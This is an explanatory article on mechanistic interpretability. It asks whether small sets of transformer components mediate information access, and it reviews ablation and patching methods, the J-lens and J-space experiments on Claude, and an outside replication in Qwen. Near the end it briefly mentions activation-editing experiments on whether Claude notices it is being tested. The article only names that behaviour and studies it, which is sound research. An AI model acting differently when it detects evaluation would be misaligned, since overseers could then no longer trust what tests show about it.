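# Whether small subsets of model components mediate global information access

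## What it means for a few components to control access to information

Large language models such as Claude and GPT are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A transformer has many small parts arranged in layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, and much of their work is finding out what the parts do.

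Researchers don't yet know whether a few of a model's components matter to nearly all the others. Most components might do narrow jobs while a small set carries information to wherever the rest can use it. If so, researchers could watch or alter a few dozen components instead of many thousands. Candidates include components that find facts in a long text and others that pass on which task a prompt calls for. But "carries information to the rest of the network" can mean several things, and some of them are true of every transformer because of its architecture, so the architecture needs to be explained first.

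### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At the start, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token. Each layer then adds to it, and the model uses the final version to compute a score for every possible next token. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have written so far. It does no processing of its own, and the layers have no other way to communicate.

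MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers and attention layers write to the residual stream. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons and works on one position at a time, reading the vector there and adding the result of its computation back. An attention layer contains multiple attention heads that run in parallel and can read from other positions. If a sentence mentions a bridge and later refers to "it", a head might read from the earlier word and write something about bridges into the stream at "it".

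Where a head looks and what it copies are separate matters. The attention pattern fixes where it looks: a weight $A_{i,j}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. Two matrices fix what it copies. $W_V$ extracts part of the vector at the source, and $W_O$ turns the extract into something the head can add at the destination. Written out, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

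where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The product $W_O W_V$, or $W_{OV}$ for short, is the head's OV circuit. It stays the same whatever the text, so a researcher can study what a head would copy from the weights alone, without knowing where the head will look on any given occasion.

In this design, every later layer can read whatever a component writes at the same position, and the information stays there unless a later component deletes it. Many later layers could therefore use a given piece of content, but they may not actually use it. A single head works with only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to the same stream without interacting. Elhage and colleagues measure how much a later layer reads what an earlier one wrote by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights with the later layer's input weights.

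The residual stream is also a bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, and they must all pass information through the stream to a similar number of neurons above. But every component of the network shares the stream, so it is far from being a small subset of components.

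The other consequence is that only attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues show this with a model that has no layers. It can only predict the next token from the current one, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" and not much more. Anything else an answer needs from earlier in the text has to pass through some attention head. Together, the heads are therefore a bottleneck between positions, also by design. The design doesn't determine whether a *few* heads carry most of the information.

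There is some reason to doubt in advance that a few components control access to information. In the one-layer toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of 12 heads counted as copying heads, meaning roughly that attending to a token made the model more likely to output that same token. They acknowledge that their statistic for this is imperfect, and a one-layer model without MLPs is much simpler than Claude. Still, copying heads are not rare, so finding one does not show that it is a hub.

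A model with 40 layers of 32 heads has 1,280 heads, so 1% of them is about 13. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tests smaller models with 336 or 784 heads, where 1% is about three or eight. One of the models with 336 heads has 250,880 MLP neurons, and 1% of those is more than 2,500.

### The global workspace

The idea that a system's many specialised parts might share a narrow channel is older than transformers. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) traces the term "global workspace" to early artificial intelligence, where it meant a short-lived memory that let many specialised programs work on a problem together. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars turned the idea into a theory of consciousness, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache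 later developed a neuronal version. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) distinguishes a single workspace, made of heavily interconnected neurons with long-range connections, from a set of specialised processors for functions such as perception, movement and memory.

The theory has three parts that matter for a comparison with a language model. Specialised processes run in parallel and mostly on their own. A shared store has limited capacity, so contents compete to enter it. Whatever enters is then broadcast, which makes it available to all the specialised processes at once. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, give the usual picture of a theatre, with a small lit stage and an audience of specialists sitting in the dark.

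Transformers fit the global workspace picture badly in some respects. As Chandaria and colleagues point out, every token can attend to every earlier one in parallel, and nothing in the architecture forces a selection. If a transformer has a limited-capacity channel, training must therefore have produced it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude has developed something like a workspace. They concede that Claude has no obviously separable input processors and that the broadcast they describe happens in a single pass through the layers, without the feedback loops that the theory assigns to the brain. They take no side in the separate dispute over whether such a channel would have anything to do with subjective experience.

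The theory also lacks a ready-made test. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (2020), which presents a rival account, argues that the meaning of "broadcasting" becomes unclear once one tries to define it formally. That objection seems fair, and it helps to distinguish three words that are often used interchangeably.

A *bottleneck* is a point that all information of some type must pass through, with less capacity than there is on either side, so blocking it stops the flow. A *hub* is a component with unusually many connections in and out. Other routes may exist, so removing a hub might do a lot of damage or hardly any. *Broadcast* means that one piece of content reaches many receivers. A telephone exchange is a hub that doesn't broadcast, since each call goes to one person. The residual stream makes whatever a component writes available to every later layer at that position, without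 needing a special component to distribute it. Evidence of broadcast therefore doesn't establish that there is a hub, and neither one rules out other routes through the network.

### Components and directions

The question about small sets of parts concerns components, which are physical parts of the network that someone can switch off, such as a head, a neuron or a whole MLP layer. A direction, by contrast, is a pattern of activity across many units that stands for a concept. The concept "Golden Gate Bridge", for instance, can correspond to one pattern across all the numbers in the residual stream, and the same numbers carry hundreds of other patterns at the same time. There is no "Golden Gate" unit to remove. A researcher can subtract the pattern from the stream, but this changes the stream's contents and leaves every component in place.

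Special components are easy to confuse with special directions because the brain version of the workspace theory is about components. It predicts dedicated neurons with their own shape and location. Gurnee and colleagues found a special set of directions in Claude, and these run through the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, identify this as one of the differences from the brain, but add that it matters little for whether machines can have conscious processing. It matters a great deal for whether a small subset of components controls access to information. Hundreds of heads might each write a little into one important direction, so that no head is special, or a dozen heads might do nearly all the writing. Experiments on directions alone cannot distinguish between these two cases.

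### Switching parts off

To find out whether a component matters, researchers intervene on it and see what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a small made-up circuit in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score for "Prize". No other component matters in this example, though real circuits are never this simple.

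The crudest test is zero ablation, which overwrites the head's output with zeros. "Nobel" no longer reaches the neuron, which receives only "Peace", and the score for "Prize" drops. But zero is an arbitrary value. The head may also add a fixed vector on every text, and later layers may have come to depend on it. Zeroing the head removes that vector too, so the model may perform worse because it is in a state that never occurred in training. A drop for that reason would tell us little about "Nobel".

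Mean ablation addresses part of this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies from text to text and keeps whatever is constant. In this example, it removes "Nobel" and keeps the fixed vector.

Patching is even more precise. The researcher runs the model on a second text, say "World Peace", saves the head's output, and inserts it into the run on "Nobel Peace". If "Prize" is no longer the top prediction, the head was carrying information that distinguishes "Nobel" from "World". Patching detects only the effects of differences between the two texts, so the choice of second text determines what the experiment can find.

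Patching also works in reverse, by inserting outputs from the "Nobel Peace" run into a run on two random words, and the two directions can give different results. Inserting only the head's output does not restore "Prize", because the neuron also needs "Peace". Inserting the neuron's output does restore it. The head is therefore necessary here but not sufficient, as one might expect of a component that only delivers information.

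All of these tests share a weakness. Removing almost any part of a network may hurt its performance, so a drop means little until we know what removing some other part would have done. A matched control tests this by applying the same intervention to an equal number of comparable components. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The model was given four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should then have produced the fourth. Huang ranked the heads by how much zeroing each one hurt performance on half of the examples, then measured the top five again on the other half.

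| Heads zeroed, one at a time | Average loss in log-probability of the right word (nats) |
|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Five random heads, mean of 1,000 draws | 0.029 |
| Five other heads from the same layers, mean of 1,000 draws | 0.051 |

A loss of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the 1,000 random draws matched it, so these heads clearly matter, but it is less clear what they matter for. Huang also tested them on arithmetic questions to see whether the damage was specific to copying. The evidence that it was specific was weak (p = 0.078) and got weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect everything that comes after, so disabling the five may just disrupt the model in general.

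### Five questions for every case

With these distinctions it is possible to say what a good case for a small controlling set would need. It comes to five questions.

1. **Is the set small?** Thirteen heads out of 1,280 would be. But the count only means something relative to the type of component, and the set has to stay the same from one task to the next. If every task has its own ten vital heads and the lists barely overlap, then there are many small circuits and no common channel. There is a limit at the fine end as well. Mishra found that the effect of removing a single neuron was too small to measure reliably, and that rankings only became reproducible for groups of around 100 neurons. Single heads are large enough to measure, which is one good reason why so much of the evidence concerns them.

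2. **Does it carry content that varies with the input?** A part can be vital and carry no information at all, in the way a building needs its foundations. A head that adds the same vector to every text might be like that. Zero ablation cannot tell such a head from a messenger. Mean ablation does better, and patching better still, because it tests whether the output follows the content: change what the head delivers from one country to another, and the answer should change to match.

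3. **Do many computations use that content?** This is the "global" in global access, and it takes more than one benchmark to show it. A head that helps with a single task is a specialist, however large its effect. The strongest evidence would trace one message to several receivers. Path patching, a finer version of patching that Heimersheim and Nanda also describe, can do this, since it lets the altered output reach one chosen component and hides it from all the others. It is slow work in a large model. The cheaper substitute is to remove the set and test many different tasks, which shows that the damage is broad but leaves open whether one message or a hundred unrelated ones went missing.

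4. **Does removing the set hurt more than a matched control?** An equal number of components is the minimum, and it is not enough. Mishra removed 40 of the 336 heads of a small reasoning model, choosing the ones that had mattered least to its written reasoning, and the model kept about half of its accuracy on school maths problems. Removing 40 heads chosen by the size of their weights left it at 1.2%. With that much spread between sets of the same size, one or two control sets prove very little, and a serious comparison needs many draws from the same layers. The set should also go all at once. Huang's figures average over heads removed singly, and such effects need not add up. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra found that the summed effects of single removals pointed towards a slight improvement every time, while removing the whole group did harm in 90% of cases. Ablation can mislead in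 other ways too, for instance when a backup head takes over the job.

5. **What do the receivers do with the content?** Of the five questions this is probably the one that experiments answer least often. A receiver might only pass the message on. If an early part of the network has already worked out "Rome" and a head carries "Rome" to the last position, where the model outputs it, that is relay, and the head is a pipe. Or a receiver might combine the message with what it already knows. If the message is "Italy", one receiver could turn it into a capital, another into a currency and a third into a language. That is recombination, and it is what the workspace theory needs. Baars and colleagues compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which sends one signal to everybody and leaves it to each listener to work out what it means where they are. The neuron in the toy circuit recombines, since it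 gets "Nobel" from the head, has "Peace" in front of it already, and produces a word that neither of them contains. But it is only one neuron. A head that delivered "Nobel" to it and to nothing else would do well on this question and fail the third.

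## The representations Claude can report and reason with

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the observation that people can usually describe a conscious thought when asked. Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns of activity that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, now or later, and then tested whether Claude also reasons with them. These patterns are directions in the residual stream, not components, so almost none of the experiments below can show that a few components control anything. The experiments do show what a hub would have to carry.

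Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

If a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one layer and one token position, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the model's final vector at that position. Attention carries information forward, so the final vectors at later positions shift too. For small enough changes, the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian relates the two. Each entry in the matrix is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the earlier vector changes.

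The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix over many texts. The result is one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the end of the network at position $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later position. The average runs over the starting positions $t$, the affected positions $t'$, and 1,000 128-token prompts from text like that used in training.

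To read an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of the words that the activation makes Claude more likely to say, on average across contexts. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$, called a J-lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token.

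Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts helps separate what a pattern stands for from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. When a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a push towards "spider" makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would link the pattern to both words. Few other prompts lead the model from spiders to numbers, so over a thousand prompts the link to "8" mostly averages out and the link to "spider" remains. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the averaging the conceptual heart of the method. Even a lens built from only ten prompts did better than two older lenses at finding the intermediate steps of a computation.

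One of those is the logit lens, which applies $W_U$ directly to the intermediate activation, equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. It assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer, which is roughly true late in the network but false earlier. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top concept from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" rank higher.

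The tuned lens, the other older method, fits a separate map at each layer to predict the model's eventual output. It does this so well that it tends to miss the intermediate steps. When Claude had to work out "Mars" to answer a question with "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues count this as a strength, which is reasonable for a tool meant to find intermediate steps.

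Layer numbers run from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. Up to about layer 38, the J-lens lists are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they contain recognisable concepts, and in the last few layers they switch to the token Claude is about to produce. The early layers may contain nothing that Claude could put into words, or the lens may fail to read what is there.

### The J-space and the coordinate swap

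The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, and a sum of enough of them can produce any activation at all. On their own they therefore don't single out any part of the stream. The J-space gets its meaning from a restriction to sums of a few vectors in positive amounts:

$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

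The $v_i$ are J-lens vectors, $S$ is the small set of them in use, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Geometrically, J-space is a union of many narrow cones, one for each possible choice of vectors. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that union, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting it.

To find out whether Claude uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another. Take "spider" and "ant". They put the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and corrects for the overlap between the two vectors. Then they exchange the two amounts and write the difference back:

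$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. For example, a hypothetical activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors doesn't change.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens list at intermediate layers. When the researchers swap "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the answer changes to "6".

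Changing "spider" changed the answer, so some later computation must have used it. The list alone couldn't show this, because a readable "spider" could be like a scoreboard, which records the game without affecting the play. The scoreboard comparison comes from *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary. The swap doesn't show which components wrote "spider" into the stream or which ones read it.

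The researchers repeated the test on 50 similar two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the replacement became Claude's top output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Splitting a concept in two

In one test of reporting, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it in one word. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens list just before Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the representation of "Soccer" with that of "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, the researchers told Claude that they might plant a thought in its activations, then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. Claude reported lightning when it had to say what it had detected, and did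 not say the word earlier in its response. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the planted one in a majority of trials.

The J-space can also contain things that Claude never says. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but "orange" appeared in the list halfway through the word "crookedly". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, it again wrote only the sentence, but the list contained "nine" and then, at deeper layers, "seven".

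These results alone don't show that the J-space is special, because the rest of the activation might drive the answers equally well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each concept without the lens. For the two-step questions, they averaged Claude's activations over prompts that hint at the same unspoken concept in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. For the reporting test, they took the activation just before Claude answered a request to talk about the concept and subtracted an average over other concepts. They then split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

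| What they swapped | Reporting: new item reaches the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance in the two-step representations, and a median of 6–7% in the reporting ones, but it produced most of the effect on Claude's reasoning and reports.

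After a swap of only the remainder, later layers may detect the new concept there and write it into the J-space. The bottom row shows results with clamping, which prevents this by holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. The success rate on two-step questions then falls from 28% to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's influence passes through the J-space. But clamping also keeps the *original* concept in the J-space, so later layers receive two conflicting signals, and some of the fall may come from the old concept overpowering the new one.

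### One argument for many questions

A workspace must let different computations use the same content, not just pass it from one step to the next. To test this, the researchers gave Claude several unfinished sentences about France and made the same edit in the J-space each time, replacing "France" with "China". Claude's answer changed from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, and from Europe to Asia for the continent. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude uses one representation of the country for all these answers. If each answer had depended on a separate copy, the same edit could have changed only one of them.

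This is recombination because the edit inserts the same vector on every prompt, and the later layers must combine it with the question to arrive at the right fact about China. However, these sentences name France outright, so the swap also overwrites a word that Claude has just read, and it would be surprising if that had no downstream effect. The spider test doesn't have this problem because Claude had inferred the swapped concept.

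The full experiment ran 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 trials. At double strength, which subtracts twice as much of the old concept and adds twice as much of the new one, it did so in 101.

Trials with countries succeeded 42 times out of 48, accounting for more than half of the 76 successes overall. None of the 48 trials with number words succeeded. Trials with months sometimes succeeded, and those with animals rarely did. The evidence for a shared, reusable representation is therefore very good for countries but patchy for the other categories tested.

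Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and number words were the most weakly present. Claude may handle small numbers by some other route, or it may use directions that the J-lens vectors for words like "three" don't match, in which case the lens is at fault. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations. In failed trials, the new answer often moved up the ranking without reaching the top, which would explain why a stronger push helped.

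### Automatic and flexible tasks

Under workspace theory, practised, routine processing should continue without the workspace. So if everything Claude did went through the J-space, the J-space would look less like a workspace and more like the residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space across the tokens of the question. Claude then said the language was French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and when asked for the currency used before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. But Claude still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted into the Spanish text.

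The Spanish text stayed in the input throughout, so Claude could have ignored the edit every time. It followed the edit on nearly every trial that involved naming the language or reasoning from it, and hardly ever on the other two tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all four tasks, so finding a concept in the J-space doesn't prove that Claude is using it for the task.

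A second experiment used line width. To continue a passage with regular line breaks, Claude has to keep track of roughly how many characters fit on a line. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 token positions in one example, and it answered "46". Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to "65". When Claude was asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The same swap did not move the line breaks, but this result is weaker than it looks because the J-space had no numbers during that task, which left little to swap. The more informative finding is that the count appears in the J-space only when a question calls for it.

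To get a broader picture, the researchers removed the J-space's main contents. At every token position, over a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's projection onto each. They spared the vectors for Claude's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. Because the ten directions differ from one position to the next, this method removes whatever is active at the time rather than a fixed part of the network.

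In its heaviest form, which covers the widest range of layers, the ablation took two-step reasoning from near-perfect to near zero. Across the whole set of 14 tasks the results split sharply:

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even in the heaviest form | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
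| Falls well below an intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step reasoning, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summaries, open trivia questions, sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same school maths problems, but Claude could write out its working in one and had to answer immediately in the other. The ablation reduced its performance much less when it could write out its working. This fits the workspace account, since written steps no longer have to be in the J-space.

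The "automatic versus flexible" label fits the table less well. Trivia questions require recalling a single fact, which is hardly flexible reasoning, yet performance on them dropped sharply, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions did not. All five tasks on which performance held up require Claude to pick from a few options or point to words already in the text, while the impaired tasks require it to produce something new. So the J-space may matter as much for generating content as for reasoning with it. That can't be the whole explanation either, because the ablated model still wrote fluently, and its next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less than its answers to two-step questions.

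The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict in advance whether an arbitrary task will need it. Until someone can, it is safer to claim only that some tasks depend heavily on J-space directions and others barely do.

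The drop in two-step reasoning also needs to be compared with the effect of other damage of the same size. The researchers ran this control most thoroughly in a related experiment that asked Claude to describe its own experience. Ablating the J-space made the descriptions flat and mechanical, while disturbances of equal size in other directions left them close to normal. The effect was less selective with larger ablations or ablations in later layers, which began to make the text incoherent.

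### How much the J-space holds

To estimate the number of active directions, the researchers rebuilt each activation from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next vector helped less than a random direction would. Through the middle layers, the median stopping point was around 25 vectors. These vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions could explain. *J-Space* points out that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or holds a tenth of its information. Variance measures how much activations differ from one another, and a small difference can have large effects.

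Twenty-five directions also represent fewer than 25 ideas. Dehaene and colleagues note that several words in a list may describe facets of one object or scene, which would inflate the count. An experiment with lists of 80 words supports this. When the words were unrelated, the J-space contained only about six of the words Claude had read at any moment across all the middle layers combined, and one or two at a single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present within the first few items, including animals Claude hadn't reached yet. The J-space seems to have represented the idea "animals" through many animal words. After the list switched to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animal words.

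Contents compete only in some circumstances. When Claude was told to concentrate on two concepts while copying a sentence, both were present at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and an arithmetic problem rarely shared a token. Where one was present, the other was also present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled comparison. The competition mostly affected the arithmetic, where the answer appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

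These limits apply separately at each token position. Attention lets Claude retrieve what it represented at any earlier position, as long as an earlier layer computed it, so Claude has access to far more than six ideas over a whole text. The J-space is therefore a poor match for a strict bottleneck.

### Whether the result is circular

The J-lens picks out directions because changing them changes what Claude says. The main finding is that changing these directions has that effect, so it may only restate the criterion used to select them.

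The results of the simplest tests mostly follow from how the directions are defined. A direction that makes "Rugby" more likely will naturally lead Claude to report rugby. Gurnee and colleagues say they expected some such link from the definition, and *J-Space* agrees that it's unsurprising. The definition doesn't guarantee the results of the reasoning tests, though. The vector for "ant" is the direction that, averaged over a thousand unrelated texts, makes "ant" more likely, which doesn't imply that it should produce "6" on a question about legs.

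The swap might be changing the answer directly. Spiders are associated with the number eight, so the "spider" vector could contain a little of "8", and the "ant" vector a little of "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself at different depths. If the concept swap were changing the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth. But the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth.

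Arithmetic shows this more clearly. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude works out 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 in the J-space made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead made the top answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so later layers were calculating with it, not just being pushed towards a particular output. But swapping the 4 or the 17 did almost nothing, which suggests that Claude does the first addition outside the J-space.

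In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe. They then removed the J-lens vector for "France" in the early part of the middle layers. Over 63 such items, Claude became about five times more likely to say the implied word, although on the simplest reading of the definition it should have become less likely. Claude apparently needs the representation to avoid the word. Removing the vector for a different concept from the same category had a smaller effect. In later layers, removing the "France" vector did make the word less likely.

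So the charge of circularity fails for reasoning. It is stronger against the claim that the J-space is privileged, which rests on comparing the J-space with the remainder. The J-lens favours directions that later layers respond to strongly, so swapping the J-space part of a representation should have a larger effect than swapping the remainder. A stricter test would compare the J-space with other directions that have equally strong average effects but don't correspond to words.

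The comparison with the older lenses partly addresses this. Their vectors stand for the same words as the J-lens vectors, yet swaps along them succeeded less often in all three Claude models, and deleting them from two-step questions disturbed the output only about half as much. But the J-lens has an advantage from the start, because it selects directions for their causal effect and neither older lens does.

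The J-space may be a separate format that Claude developed for sharing information, or it may just be the set of directions to which later layers are most sensitive. The two are hard to distinguish by their role in broadcast, because a direction that many later computations respond to already does most of what a shared format would do.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, but many ordinary concepts take more than one token. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so someone reading the list has to guess the rest. Swaps can also fail for these concepts. For example, replacing the first fragment of "Tchaikovsky" with the first fragment of "Beethoven" doesn't change Claude's answer about a composer's nationality.

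As a partial remedy, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages that stop just before it would naturally appear and averaged Claude's activations at that point. They then corrected the average for what all the words have in common and for how activations usually vary. With these vectors, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven does change "Russian" to "German". On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as concepts got longer. Like the tuned lens, however, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer at layers where Claude should still be working on an intermediate step.

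The single-token limit affects how to read the other results. Some swaps may have failed because the concept has no single-token name, or because Claude's representation of it doesn't match the nearest token. The remainder, which seems unimportant in the split tests, may include parts of the workspace that the lens misses. The 10% figure also depends on the word list used to measure it, so a richer list could raise it.

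The lists also omit how concepts relate to each other. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which belongs to which, though Claude may well represent those relations in a form that a ranking of separate words can't capture.

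## Tests in other models and by outside researchers

Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude. Since Gurnee and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, outside researchers have applied the same methods to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and questioned what the results mean. Most of this work concerns the J-space, the set of representations that Claude can report, and not particular components.

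### A replication in Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the invited commentaries that Anthropic published alongside the one by Dehaene and colleagues. He and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Alibaba model with 64 layers. They averaged over 25 prompts, whereas Anthropic had used 1,000, and then repeated several of the experiments.

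| Test | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind during another task | Moderate success |
| Comparing the lens directions of different layers | Bands of similar layers, less distinct than Claude's |
| Text in several languages, text with typos | Replicated |
| Associations with a word | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
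| Swapping the intermediate step of a two-step question | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Planning the end of a line of poetry, multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold in Qwen. The table supports this more strongly for reading concepts than for showing how the model uses them. The tests with two-step questions, poetry and arithmetic are among those he finds most convincing in Claude, because a later computation has to use the swapped concept. In Qwen, one of these tests gave an ambiguous result and the other two failed. He suggests that his team may have made mistakes or that Qwen may be too weak. The second explanation is plausible, because a model that can't do the arithmetic without writing out the steps has no intermediate result to swap. For now, though, the best evidence that later layers calculate with J-space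 content comes only from Claude.

The two-step result has a simpler explanation, which Nanda works through with France and Paris. Suppose the model represents "Paris" roughly as "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, and "Beijing" as "China" plus the same direction. Then the difference between the capitals is the same as the difference between the countries:

$$v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}} \approx v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}}$$

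Swapping France for China would then change the answer from Paris to Beijing without any later layer looking up China's capital. The model would compute "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add them together.

In Claude, swapping the concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, and Nanda accepts that this counts against this explanation. In Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined. He thinks the questions that Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris.

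This also matters for the Claude results, because most of the successes involved countries when one swap had to change the answers to several questions. A general "Frenchness" could most easily shift the capital, the language and the continent together in those cases. The arithmetic results in Claude are harder to explain this way, because the effect of swapping in 63 depended on which step it replaced.

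Nanda offers simpler explanations for some other findings too. English words may dominate the J-lens lists for foreign text partly because their output vectors are larger, which would give them more extreme scores. He also puts less weight on experiments in which Claude writes freely after an edit, such as those on whether it notices that it is being tested. The edit may just make Claude more or less likely to write a word like "test", and writing the word may change what it does next.

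### What a shared representation would need

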